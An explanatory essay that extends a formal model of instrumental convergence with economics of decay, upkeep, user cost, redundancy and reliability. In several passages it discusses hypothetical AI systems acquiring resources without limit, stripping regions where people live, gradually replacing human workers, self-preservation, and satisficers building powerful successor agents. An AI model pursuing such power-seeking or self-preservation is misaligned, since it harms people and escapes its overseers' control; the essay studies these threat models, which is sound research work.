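The theorems apply to only one model, which people sometimes forget. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post by a doctoral student in computer science, explains the results informally. A commenter objected to its description of instrumental convergence as proven, arguing that all anyone can do is write down toy models in which something like instrumental convergence happens. This leaves open how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model and how relevant the model is to reality. The student agreed and promised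 to edit the post. The commenter expected instrumental convergence to hold up in many toy models, but did not test any changes.

The rule for the next step's pool is a natural part to change. In the original formula, unallocated resources (Rᵗ − ⋃ᵢ Rᵢᵗ) pass into the new pool exactly as they were. The agent can lose a resource only by using it, because Gᵢ may return less than went in. The model can therefore represent a saw breaking during use in the forest, but not one rusting in storage. Transitions are also deterministic, so the agent knows in advance what it will lose by each use.

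If some idle items instead disappear at each step, the first part of the rule becomes D(Rᵗ − ⋃ᵢ Rᵢᵗ), where D removes the decayed items. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not consider this variant or the one with random losses below.

When D's removal of an item does not depend on what else is in the pool, their proofs need only one new exception. A pool that contains another still contains it after both decay, as the proof of Lemma 1 requires. In Theorem 2, the cheap lunch already delivers each resource one step before the agent uses it, so the new resources never sit idle. The exception arises when null actions in region i preserve items that would decay elsewhere, because the agent may lose those items when it replaces the null actions with a cheap lunch.

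In the Bit Universe, h would still end as X X X even if all idle energy leaked away after each step. The agent in the example burns a bit in one step and spends the energy in the next, so it has no idle energy to lose. Leakage matters more if the agent has many regions to burn but can set only one bit at a time. In the original model, such an agent could burn everything at once and store the energy for later. With leakage, it has to burn each bit just before it needs the energy. The agent still does equally well, because unburned bits never decay and only the final state counts. Leakage therefore delays the losses of the people in h but doesn't reduce them.

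### Energy that goes missing

Suppose each unit of energy is lost with probability p before the agent can use it, however quickly it acts. The losses are independent, and the agent sees whether a unit has arrived before it burns another bit.

When the agent burns a 1 in region a to set a 0 in region b, it gives up w_a for certain and gains w_b with probability 1 − p. The trade pays only if:

(1 − p) × w_b > w_a

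Failed attempts do not change this condition, because the agent faces the same choice again with its next bit. Setting Z bits takes Z/(1 − p) burned bits on average, provided there are enough bits to burn. With g's weight at 3, the numbers are:

| Probability of loss (p) | Weight at which a 1 in h becomes safe | Average bits burned to set 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 133 |
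| 0.5 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

Random losses therefore have two opposite effects. They protect things the agent values a little, since it will no longer sacrifice a 1 in h for a small chance of a better 1 in g. But if the weight of h is 0, the agent gives up nothing by burning a bit there, so it will do so for any chance of success. Losses protect such a region only if p is 1, and they increase the number of bits the agent wants from it.

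For example, suppose h contains 150 bits and has a weight of 0, and the agent wants to set 100 bits elsewhere. Without losses, it needs 100 bits from h and has no use for the other 50. If it loses half its energy, burning all 150 bits lets it set only about 75 on average, so it will almost certainly burn all of h and still be unable to set all 100.

This result depends on burning using no energy. If burning a bit used 0.3 units of energy on average and the agent lost three quarters of the energy it produced, it would get back only 0.25 units per bit and would have no reason to use h for energy. MIRI's proviso about the resources used in extraction matters here, because losses can make a resource worth less than what it takes to get it. The original definition of a cheap lunch excludes this problem, because a cheap lunch always returns its inputs.

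### Agents that can make mistakes or break

One limit that Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge is that their agent always finds the best strategy, which they say amounts to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. Real systems have to use heuristics and approximations, so the model may have little bearing on which strategies a particular system will find, and it can't show when such a system would start stripping regions. They are still confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer would very likely strip the same regions "if it could figure out how to do so". They also suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as getting more computing power or becoming more rational, which an omniscient agent would not need.

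The second limit is that the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. It has no body in any of the regions, so nothing that happens there can damage it, and the model has no natural way to represent self-preservation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest some workarounds, which they call somewhat ad hoc. A modeller could represent death by stipulating that the agent loses every useful action if certain regions enter certain states, or represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires some resource. The wider problem of describing agents that are part of their environment later became known as *embedded agency*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey, points out that such agents must reason about themselves as physical systems, with parts that someone can modify and that can work against each other.

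The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how they will respond to each of its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that a framework in which agents reason about the environment that contains them might better describe several similarly powerful agents competing for resources.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Mark Neyer (2022), who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, argues that giving the agent a body could change the result. He imagines an AI system that doesn't fully understand the world and whose parts can break at random. It depends on power plants, chip factories and trade routes that it can't fully see, so it might destroy something it needs while believing it was only using spare resources. Neyer concludes that the system could turn out to be extremely gentle, because taking care of the agents around it may be the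 least risky strategy. He thinks none of the model's simplifications changes the conclusion by itself, but several together might.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong were sceptical. Richard Ngo expected an advanced AI system to be able to solve most of these problems. He asked Neyer for the strongest case that breakdown would remain a serious risk until such systems acquired some particular capability, such as nanotechnology. Neyer answered that the solutions would still take resources. He wrote that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is really hard, while a human can do it on about 90 watts. Ngo accepted this as a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually replacing them with automation. Donald Hobson thought that an AI system would use human workers only until it had reliable robots of its own, and that it would not wreck a power plant before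 it had a better one.

The original model can partly represent Neyer's scenario. Suppose region h contains repair crews who produce spare parts at every step as long as the agent leaves them alone. An agent indifferent to h will still keep the crews if their parts are worth more to it than what it could get by stripping the region. It will stop protecting them once it can get parts using fewer resources. Neyer's case for gentleness rests mostly on the agent's uncertainty about which people and machines it depends on, which the model does not include. Hobson replies that a capable system would know at least as much about its power supply as we do.

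## Resources that wear out and need upkeep

Leaking energy changed little in the Bit Universe because the agent there needs each unit of energy only once and cares only about the final state. Decay matters more to an agent that uses the same equipment year after year. A machine that helps such an agent only a little may not be worth replacing whenever it wears out.

### Stock and flow

Take an agent whose final goal is to forecast rain accurately, and which scatters cheap sensors over the countryside. The number of sensors in place at a given moment is its *stock*, and the number it adds each year is a *flow*. If a share δ of the stock wears out every year, then:

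next stock = (1 − δ) × stock + new acquisitions

If the agent adds *a* sensors every year, its stock settles at *a*/δ, where yearly losses (δ × stock) equal additions. With 125 new sensors a year and a decay rate of 0.05, the stock settles at 2,500. An agent that starts with none has about 1,000 after ten years, 1,600 after twenty and 2,300 after fifty. If it starts with 5,000, its stock falls toward the same 2,500.

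Because sensors wear out, a constant intake can only support a stock of a certain size, and an agent that wants to keep a larger stock needs a higher yearly intake. If sensors lasted forever, any steady intake would eventually build up a stock of any size.

In *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, the economist Dale Jorgenson (1967) uses a continuous version of this equation for a firm's machines and buildings. The equation assumes that equipment loses a fixed share each year, which real equipment usually doesn't do. A sensor, for example, may work perfectly for twenty years and then fail. Jorgenson defends the assumption with a result from renewal theory, the part of probability theory that deals with repeated replacement. If the stock is constant or grows at a constant rate, replacements approach a fixed share of it, whatever the lifetimes of individual items.

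For example, an agent with 100 sensors that each last twenty years replaces five a year if their ages are evenly spread. If it bought them all at once, it replaces none for twenty years and then all 100. Jorgenson reports that Meyer and Kuh looked for this kind of bunching in firms' investment and found no evidence of it. It might still occur for an agent that acquired its whole stock at once.

### The user cost of one more unit

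To decide how many sensors the agent should hold, we compare their benefit with their cost. Suppose K sensors give forecasts worth 100√K euros a year. The first hundred are then worth 1,000 euros a year, and the next hundred add only about 414. Each sensor costs c = 10 euros, though c can stand for anything the agent gives up to get a unit, such as time or energy. The agent discounts the future at a rate r of 5% a year, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.95, since r = 1/γ − 1.

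To hold one extra sensor for a year, the agent pays 10 euros now. A year later 0.95 of the sensor remains, so the agent can buy 0.95 fewer new ones and save 9.50. But with a discount rate of 5%, paying 10 euros now is as bad as paying 10.50 in a year. The extra sensor therefore costs the agent 1 euro for the year. In general, this *user cost* is:

c(1 + r) − c(1 − δ) = c(r + δ)

Jorgenson describes the user cost of capital as the rent a firm should charge itself for its own equipment. Johns Hopkins University's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives Jorgenson's formula for this rent from the case of an investor who buys a machine, rents it out and resells it. If the machine's price is constant, the rent has to cover the wear on the machine and the interest the investor could have earned by putting the money in a bank.

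The agent should acquire sensors until one more adds exactly the user cost to the yearly benefit. With K sensors in place, another adds about 50/√K a year. Setting this equal to 1 gives √K = 50, so the best stock is 2,500. If a fifth of the sensors wear out each year, the user cost rises to 2.50 and the best stock falls to 400. The last column below is the number of sensors the agent then has to replace each year, δ × K:

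| Decay rate (δ) | User cost per year | Best stock | Yearly replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 6,944 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 400 | 80 |

Because √K never stops rising, another sensor would always help this agent, yet in every row it stops acquiring sensors at a definite point. With a decay rate of 0, it stops only because it discounts the future. If it didn't discount the future either, the user cost would be 0 and it would have no reason to stop. Holding a resource also has no user cost in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

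The user cost also makes planning easier. Jorgenson shows that a firm which charges itself this rent and maximizes profit at each moment also maximizes its present value. The sensor agent therefore needs to know only the current price, the discount rate, the decay rate and how fast the price is changing, and can do without a detailed long-term plan. This assumes the agent can adjust its stock freely. If large orders are slow or expensive to install, it will approach the best stock more gradually.

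The rate of price change matters because Bostrom expects resources to become much easier to acquire. Jorgenson's full formula subtracts the yearly rise in the price from c(r + δ), so a falling price adds to the user cost. If sensors cost 10 euros today and the price is falling by 1 euro a year, the user cost at a decay rate of 0.05 is 2 euros instead of 1. The best stock today is then only 625, because it makes sense to wait for cheaper sensors.

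But if the price keeps falling by 10% a year, the user cost falls at the same rate and the best stock grows by about 23% a year. The stock passes 2,500 after about seven years and keeps growing as long as the price falls. Decay therefore delays the point at which a large stock becomes worthwhile, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's forecast of unlimited acquisition.

### Holding for later

Omohundro argued that agents should acquire resources early, partly because they can then use them for longer. Whether an early start gives longer use depends on the kind of resource. Jorgenson distinguishes durable goods, which provide a service throughout their lives, from inventories, whose items the agent can consume only once. A sensor is a durable good, and a tank of fuel is an inventory.

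An agent that won't need fuel for ten years gains nothing by having it sooner. If 5% of the fuel evaporates each year, the agent has to store 1.67 litres today for every litre it will need, or 9.3 litres if 20% evaporates. Unless the price is about to rise steeply, it should buy the fuel later. Omohundro's other reason for acting early, that someone else might take the resource first, still applies, but the agent has to weigh that risk against the fuel it would lose in storage.

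### What decay does not limit

The best stock was finite because each extra sensor added less than the one before. Jorgenson also assumes diminishing returns, so his theory can't show that an agent will stop acquiring resources if its returns don't diminish.

Suppose instead that every sensor is worth 1.20 euros a year, however many the agent already has. At a decay rate of 0.05, the user cost is 1 euro and every further sensor is worth buying. At a decay rate of 0.20, the user cost is 2.50 euros and the agent shouldn't buy any. When the value per sensor is constant like this, decay can change the number the agent should buy from as many as possible to none, but it never leads the agent to stop in between.

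This could easily happen with a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the agent can get steel and electricity in proportion to its machines, the thousandth machine makes as many paperclips as the first. Each additional paperclip also counts just as much toward the goal, however many the agent has already made.

Decay can still limit such an agent if another constraint also applies. If the agent can get at most 100 sensors a year, its stock levels off at 2,000 with a decay rate of 0.05, even though it would like more. Rising upkeep has a similar effect. Suppose a larger network is harder to run, so each additional sensor adds 0.0001 euros to the yearly upkeep of every sensor already in place. If a sensor is worth 1.20 euros a year and has a user cost of 1 euro, adding more stops being worthwhile at a stock of 2,000, where each new sensor adds a total of 0.20 euros a year to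 the upkeep of the others.

Intake need not stay limited if the resource can produce more of itself, like the self-replicating spacecraft in Bostrom's argument. If each machine builds g new machines a year and a fraction δ of the stock wears out, the stock changes by a factor of 1 − δ + g each year, so it grows on its own only if g is greater than δ. With g at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, it grows by 5% a year and doubles in about fourteen years. With δ at 0.20, it shrinks by 10% a year, and the machines die out unless the agent brings in more from elsewhere.

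Such growth eventually runs into the limit set by the speed of light. If a fleet of probes spreads out evenly in all directions at a constant speed, the total matter it has reached grows with the cube of time, but the amount it newly reaches each year grows only with the square. Without decay, the fleet can keep everything it has collected. If material decays at a constant rate δ and is of no further use once worn out, the fleet's stock approaches the yearly intake divided by δ, so it grows with the square of time and has no maximum. When the expansion has lasted ten times as long, the stock is about a hundred times as large, compared with a thousand times without decay.

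### Taking more because things wear out

An agent has to keep replacing sensors indefinitely to maintain even a finite stock. In the table above, an agent that loses 1% of its sensors a year takes 69 new ones a year, while an agent that loses 5% holds fewer sensors but takes 125 a year.

This happens because a higher decay rate has two effects. Each sensor needs replacing more often, and the agent wants fewer sensors. In this example, the yearly intake is:

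δ × K = 25δ / (r + δ)²

The agent's intake is highest when the decay rate δ equals r, which is 0.05 here. Faster decay raises intake up to that point, but beyond it the agent cuts its stock so much that its intake falls.

The comparison also depends on how long we watch. An agent with a decay rate of 0.01 first has to acquire 6,944 sensors, while one with a decay rate of 0.05 needs only 2,500. But the second agent has to replace more sensors each year, and after 80 years each has acquired 12,500 in total. From then on, the agent with less durable sensors has acquired more.

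The relationship is simpler for an agent with a fixed need. Faster decay always makes it acquire more, until keeping the resource is no longer worthwhile and the agent gives it up. For example, an agent that needs exactly 100 sensors replaces one a year at a decay rate of 0.01, five at 0.05 and twenty at 0.20.

People who need the same resource may care more about how much the agent takes each year than about how much it holds. Suppose a factory can make only 100 sensors a year. At a decay rate of 0.01, the agent's replacements leave 31 for everyone else, and at 0.20 they leave 20. At 0.05, the agent wants more than the factory can make, even though its stock is much smaller than at 0.01. Land does not wear out in the same way, so how much the agent holds would matter to other people instead.

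The agent can often slow decay by paying for upkeep. Suppose cleaning a sensor costs 0.60 euros a year and reduces its decay rate from 0.20 to 0.05. The user cost is 2.50 euros without cleaning and 1.60 euros with it (1 euro plus 0.60 for the cleaning), so cleaning is worthwhile. The best stock rises from 400 to about 977, while yearly purchases fall from 80 to about 49. The agent needs fewer new sensors but more of whatever it uses to maintain them, and its yearly spending on purchases and cleaning together rises from 800 euros to about 1,070.

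### The golden rule

An agent that doesn't discount the future has a lower user cost, so it will hold more resources. Decay gives even this agent a reason to stop accumulating, as Edmund Phelps showed for national savings in *The golden rule of accumulation* (1961). He asked what savings rate would give a country the highest long-run consumption per person. A country that saves too little has too few machines, but one that saves too much uses most of its output to maintain them.

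Phelps called the best savings rate the golden rule, because each generation saves as it would want other generations to save. *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2006) explains how the rule extends to equipment that wears out. In an economy without growth, the country should add machines until the output from one more machine would just cover that machine's yearly wear. For the sensor agent, this is the user-cost rule with r set to 0.

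With a decay rate of 0.05, each sensor costs 0.50 euros a year to replace. The agent's yearly position at different stocks is:

| Stock | Value of forecasts | Replacement cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 22,500 | 15,000 | 11,250 | 3,750 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The golden-rule stock is 10,000 sensors. With 22,500, the forecasts are much better, but after replacing worn-out sensors the agent has no more left over than it had with 2,500. With 40,000, replacements use up the whole value of the forecasts. Phelps also found that the best savings rate equals capital's share of national income. The corresponding share in this example is one half, because √K is K to the power of one half. At the golden-rule stock, the agent spends that same share of its forecasts' value on replacements.

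An agent that maintains 22,500 sensors can do better by buying no replacements for about sixteen years, until the stock has worn down to 10,000. During that time, its forecasts are still worth at least 10,000 euros a year. Once it starts replacing sensors again to stay at 10,000, it has 5,000 euros left over each year. It is better off in every year than if it had kept the larger stock, however much it discounts the future.

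Economists call the larger stock *dynamically inefficient*. The general result is called the Phelps-Koopmans theorem because Tjalling Koopmans helped with the proof. Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states that if the stock on a path stays clearly above the golden rule in the long run, some other path from the same starting point gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date.

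The golden rule is an upper limit and not necessarily a target. According to HET Website's *Neoclassical Optimal Growth*, Koopmans and David Cass accepted Phelps's reasoning about generations but denied that the golden rule is optimal. Reaching it can require a long period of sacrifice. Going from 2,500 sensors to 10,000 would cost the agent 75,000 euros and bring in an extra 1,250 a year, a return of less than 2%. An agent with a 5% discount rate should turn this down. Ray proves more generally that if a discounting agent's best path settles, it settles at or below the lowest golden-rule stock.

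Ray's proof doesn't require diminishing returns, but the Phelps-Koopmans theorem needs a condition like that. Mitra and Ray (2012), in *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule*, show that the theorem fails if output net of capital starts rising again somewhere between the golden rule and the largest sustainable stock. This might happen if the sensor network became accurate enough at some size to support a new kind of forecast. Since Ray's result covers stocks that settle down, the exceptions that matter for a discounting agent would have to involve stocks that keep changing.

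This is consistent with the claim that extra resources never hurt. If someone gives the agent 12,500 surplus sensors, it can let them wear out. The surplus hurts it only if it keeps replacing them or can't stop the upkeep.

### When to keep, replace or discard

The sensor example treats all units alike, but an agent also has to make decisions about particular things it has built, such as a piece of software or a set of notes. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind sets out a way to make these decisions. Sunehag is interested in how agents with a limited budget of work, such as computing steps, can reuse the products of earlier work.

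He compares complete plans for the next H tasks, all starting from the agent's present situation. He measures four quantities for each plan: the information the agent needs from outside, the work it does to acquire or build resources, the work it does to carry out tasks and maintain what it has, and the storage it uses. If one plan requires no more of any quantity than another, the comparison is easy. Otherwise the agent has to weight the four quantities and add them up. The work the agent does in deciding what to build also counts.

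In the simplest case, a resource takes C units of work to build and κ units per task to maintain, and it saves Δ units per task. Building it is worthwhile if:

H × (Δ − κ) > C

A coding agent that repairs faults in a large program could build an index of it. If building the index takes 600 units of work, keeping it up to date takes 20 units per task, and using it saves 50 units per task, the net saving is 30 units per task. The index then reduces total work only if the agent has more than twenty tasks ahead, so an agent with only ten should work without it.

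If the index becomes less useful over time, its upkeep can eventually take more work than it saves. Sunehag gives an example in which a resource saves work only at tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total saving keeps growing, but total upkeep grows faster and eventually exceeds it.

If the agent has already built its index, the 600 units no longer matter, because it can't get them back. Each use saves 50 units and each task requires 20 units of upkeep, so the net saving is 60 units after two tasks and 70 after four. Keeping the index until its next use at task 8 would take another 80 units of upkeep and save only 50. The agent should therefore discard the index after the fourth task, even though it would have infinitely many later uses.

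Replacing a resource such as an index can also take a lot of work if other tools depend on how the old one answers certain queries, because the new one must then preserve those answers. Sunehag proves that if a system needs T unrelated answers and can't look them up elsewhere after the switch, the work of building a compatible replacement grows in proportion to T. In his example, keeping the old system running or switching without preserving the answers takes only a fixed amount of work. If a better index saves an extra 10 units per task for the same upkeep, but takes 200 units to build and 100 to make compatible, the agent should switch only if it has more than 30 tasks ahead.

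Sunehag also compares maintenance with repair when a loss can happen by chance. Let W_maint be the work per task that prevents the loss, W_rec the work of restoring the resource afterwards, and π the probability of a loss per task without maintenance. If everything else is equal, maintenance takes less work on average when:

W_maint < π × W_rec

Suppose the index has a 5% chance per task of becoming corrupted unless the agent does 20 units of maintenance per task. If the agent would have to rebuild it from scratch, the expected repair work is 0.05 × 600 = 30 units per task, so maintenance is better. If the agent can restore the index from a backup with 100 units of work, the expected repair work falls to 5 units per task. The agent should then skip maintenance and repair the index only when it is corrupted, as long as storing the backup takes less than the equivalent of 15 units per task.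 The agent could also leave a corrupted index unrepaired and accept the extra work on each task.

Upkeep can take less work when an agent loses parts one at a time than when it loses several at once. Sunehag imagines n workers and n roles, where each role suits exactly one worker and the only way to find out who fits is by trial. In the worst case, finding the right assignment takes n(n − 1)/2 trials, or 45 for ten workers. If one worker leaves and a suitable replacement arrives, only one role is free, so no new trials are needed. If five leave together and their replacements could fit the five roles in any order, assigning them can take another ten trials.

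These are mathematical results and small constructed examples, and Sunehag doesn't test whether existing AI agents follow them. The framework also requires every plan to meet the same performance targets, so it can identify the most efficient way for an agent to finish its tasks but not how many tasks the agent should want to do. A coding agent with fifty faults to repair can calculate when building another tool would take more effort than it saves, but one that wants to repair as many faults as possible may keep finding reasons to build more. Sunehag warns that because resources help with many different goals, an agent's skill in building and keeping them doesn't show that it is serving its users' goals.

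## Resources that fail at random

The rain-forecasting agent knows what share of its sensors will wear out each year, so it can order replacements in advance. A machine that will probably work tonight, but might not, is harder to plan for. The risk of failure gives an agent a reason to hold more machines than the job needs. The same risk can also make an extra machine useless, or dangerous to the others.

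### Spares

Suppose an agent has to stop a mine from flooding overnight. A dry mine is worth V to it, one working pump is enough, and each pump fails during the night with probability p. If pumps fail independently, the chance that all n of them fail is p^n. The nth pump makes a difference only if it works and the other n − 1 fail, so it adds:

V × p^(n−1) × (1 − p)

With V at 1,000,000 and p at 0.1, the first pump adds 900,000 to expected utility, the second 90,000 and the third 9,000. The sixth adds 9, but the seventh adds only 0.9. If getting a pump lowers expected utility by 1, the agent should stop at six. If getting pumps didn't lower expected utility at all, the agent would never have a reason to stop.

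The best number of pumps depends heavily on how reliable they are:

| Chance that a pump fails (p) | Value of the first pump | Best number of pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 900,000 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 0.9999995 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent wants 917 pumps if each works only one night in a hundred, but not even one if each works only one night in two million.

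Spares help less when the agent needs several units to work at once. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the example of three computers that each work with probability 95%. At least one works about 99.99% of the time, at least two work 99.3% of the time, and all three work only 86% of the time.

### Acquiring more to be sure

The agent with the pumps can always make success a little more certain, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. How far it goes in doing so depends on how much it still has to gain.

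An agent with n pumps can gain at most V × p^n from adding more, however many it adds. With six pumps this limit is 1, compared with 1,000,000 for the dry mine. An agent with twelve pumps that stripped a planet to build more would gain at most one millionth.

The best number of pumps rises slowly as pumps get cheaper. Each tenfold fall in cost justifies one more pump, so if the cost fell to a millionth, the agent would want twelve instead of six. Raising the value of the mine a millionfold has the same effect. So even the large fall in cost that Bostrom expects would add only a few pumps. The effect is larger if each pump removes only a little of the remaining doubt. With p at 0.99, a tenfold fall in cost adds about 229 pumps.

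An agent could also *satisfice*, as the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956, by carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes some threshold, even if a better plan exists. An agent that accepts a 99% chance of a dry mine doesn't need a third pump. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not convinced that this would make a powerful system safe. They point out that building a powerful new agent to pursue the goal is a sure way to pass the threshold, so a satisficing agent may choose that plan.

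### Failures with a shared cause

The figures for six pumps look good because they assume independent failures. If all the pumps run on the same power line, one power cut stops them together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Let β be the share of each pump's failures that hit every pump at once. The chance of a flood is then approximately:

βp + ((1 − β) × p)^n

The second term shrinks as the agent adds pumps, but the first doesn't, so the chance of a flood cannot fall below about βp. With p and β both at 0.1, the limit is 0.01:

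| Pumps | Chance of a flood, independent failures | Chance of a flood, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0100005 |

In *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, a set of slides for NASA, Harden writes that an outsider might expect reliability to rise by a factor equal to the number of redundant units. In the slides' example, going from one pump to six reduces the chance of a flood by a factor of 100,000 if failures are independent, but only by a factor of ten if a tenth of failures are shared.

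The agent should still get six pumps, but a 1% chance of a flood remains, which is an expected loss of 10,000. A seventh pump of the same kind adds about 0.5. A diesel pump, which also fails one night in ten but doesn't need the power line, adds about 9,000. Shared causes of failure therefore limit how many copies of a resource are worth having, but give the agent a strong reason to acquire a different kind. Similarly, if every recount of the paperclips uses the same faulty camera, further recounts are pointless, but a set of scales might be worth a lot.

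O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* cites research in which shared causes contributed 20% to 80% of the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear reactors. These percentages describe outages of whole systems, so they are not estimates of β. Even with β at 0.1, shared failures would cause about 55% of floods in a mine with two pumps and 93% in a mine with three.

O'Connor also describes Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, which lost all three engines on the way from Miami to the Bahamas because of one maintenance error. Mechanics had not followed the installation procedure for a part of the lubrication system, so seals were missing and every engine lost oil.

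### When a spare does damage

Yellman (2006) separates failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure induces another. A power cut is an external cause that can make a spare pump worthless, but adding the spare doesn't make a power cut more likely. If the spare's own failure can start a cascade, adding it may do more harm than good.

After the September 11 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. The Farnam Street blog post *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his simplest example of how redundancy can backfire. A spare engine can keep a jet in the air if the others fail, but it can also explode or catch fire. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all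 the other engines too.

If each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a flight and one working engine is enough to land, the chance of losing the aircraft is:

| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% |
| 3 | 1.20% |
| 4 | 1.59% |

Under these assumptions, adding a second engine makes the aircraft safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than it was with one. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis to decide that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

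Suppose each pump in the mine has a one in ten thousand chance of starting a fire that does damage worth 1,000,000. Each pump then adds an expected harm of 100. The fourth pump adds 900 in protection from floods, but the fifth adds only 90, so the best number falls from six to four. Even if the agent gets a fifth pump for free, it loses 10 on average by installing it. It can avoid this loss by leaving the pump in its box, if a boxed pump can't start a fire.

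Sagan's other two mechanisms involve people. One is *social shirking*, where guards or inspectors take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. An agent that relies on people to check its work may have this problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that social shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman offers no direct evidence that these reviewers were careless, and many careful reviewers can also miss the same mistake.

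The other is *overcompensation*, where people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals failed in a joint of its booster rocket. Managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported postponing the launch because of cold weather, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient. This is Sagan's own reading. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures that had led engineers to treat growing risks as normal.

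According to Sagan, the managers' mistake was to treat a shared failure as two independent ones. An agent that estimates the chances correctly can take more risks because it has a spare, giving up some of the extra safety for something it values more, and still be better off than without the spare. But if it overestimates how much the spare protects it, it can end up worse off.

Researchers disagree about how often redundancy backfires. Yellman contends that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that published Sagan's paper, overemphasized the pitfalls. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and don't rule out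 a substantial benefit from hiring more. The pump example supports Bunn's view, since four pumps are still much better than one.

### Limits on repair

Suppose an agent has to keep a mine dry for years and can repair its pumps when they break. If each working pump has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, then five out of 500 working pumps fail each day on average. If the agent's workshop can repair at most five pumps a day, the average number working in the long run can't exceed 500, however many the agent owns.

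An agent that starts with 2,000 working pumps has about 1,050 of them running after 100 days and 575 after 300. The number falls in the same way as it did for the sensors that wore out at a steady rate, but the broken pumps remain, waiting for repair. Buying more pumps would delay the decline and lengthen the repair queue. A second workshop would raise the number the agent can keep running in the long run to 1,000.

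The limit disappears if the agent can add repair capacity as easily as it adds pumps. If robots fail at the same rate as the pumps and each can fix five others a day, one robot in every 500 is enough to maintain a fleet of any size. Neyer's remark that robots struggle to re-seat optical cables therefore bears mostly on how soon an AI system could maintain its own equipment. Until then, the number of human technicians limits how much equipment it can keep running.

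### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The agent also depends on its own computer, whose parts can fail without warning. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from such parts. He assumed that every part gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. He thought it much more realistic to let failures depend on each other, but used the simpler assumption for his calculations.

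One of his examples is a memory that holds a single yes or no by feeding its output back into itself. Each cycle carries a risk ε of reversing the answer. If the memory starts out correct, the chance that it is still correct after s cycles is:

½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^s

A stored bit with a 1% chance of flipping in each cycle is correct 57% of the time after 100 cycles, barely better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) writes that a computer with unreliable parts must actively maintain the information it stores. An agent built from such parts must therefore maintain even the notes it isn't using.

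Von Neumann's first remedy is to run three copies of a machine and let a further part output whatever the majority says. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the result is wrong with probability:

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

Three machines that are each wrong 10% of the time, combined by a voting part that is wrong 1% of the time, give the wrong answer 3.7% of the time. If the machines and the voting part are all wrong 20% of the time, the combined system is wrong 26% of the time, and the agent would do better to use only one machine. Von Neumann shows that voting can keep errors under control only if the voting part is wrong less than one sixth of the time. Above that, repeated voting pushes the error rate towards one half.

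This remedy also takes a lot of hardware. Von Neumann's proof for circuits in general needs an error rate below 0.73%, and the number of parts roughly triples with every extra step in the circuit's longest chain, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion parts. He calls the procedure impractical. The final part also limits the accuracy of the whole machine, because nothing comes after it to correct its errors.

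He therefore proposes *multiplexing*, sending each signal along a bundle of lines. For example, the machine might read a bundle as "yes" if at least 90% of its lines are active and as "no" if at most 10% are. A few broken parts then can't change the message. If the parts are reliable enough, the machine can reach any desired accuracy with sufficiently large bundles. An agent that wants to be more certain of its calculations thus has a use for more hardware, on top of any use it has for more computing power. As with the pumps, how much it should acquire depends on what each further reduction in error is worth.

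### Reserves against ruin

Spares replace units that break. A reserve protects an agent from a run of losses, which matters if the agent has to stop for good when its resources run out.

Take a trading agent that gains one unit of money each day with probability w and otherwise loses one. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its current level. It can lose the unit on the first day, or it can win first and then fall by two units, which happens with probability r². So r = (1 − w) + w × r². If w is more than one half, the solution that applies is (1 − w)/w. To lose a whole reserve of k units, the agent has to fall by one unit k times, so:

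chance of ruin = ((1 − w)/w)^k

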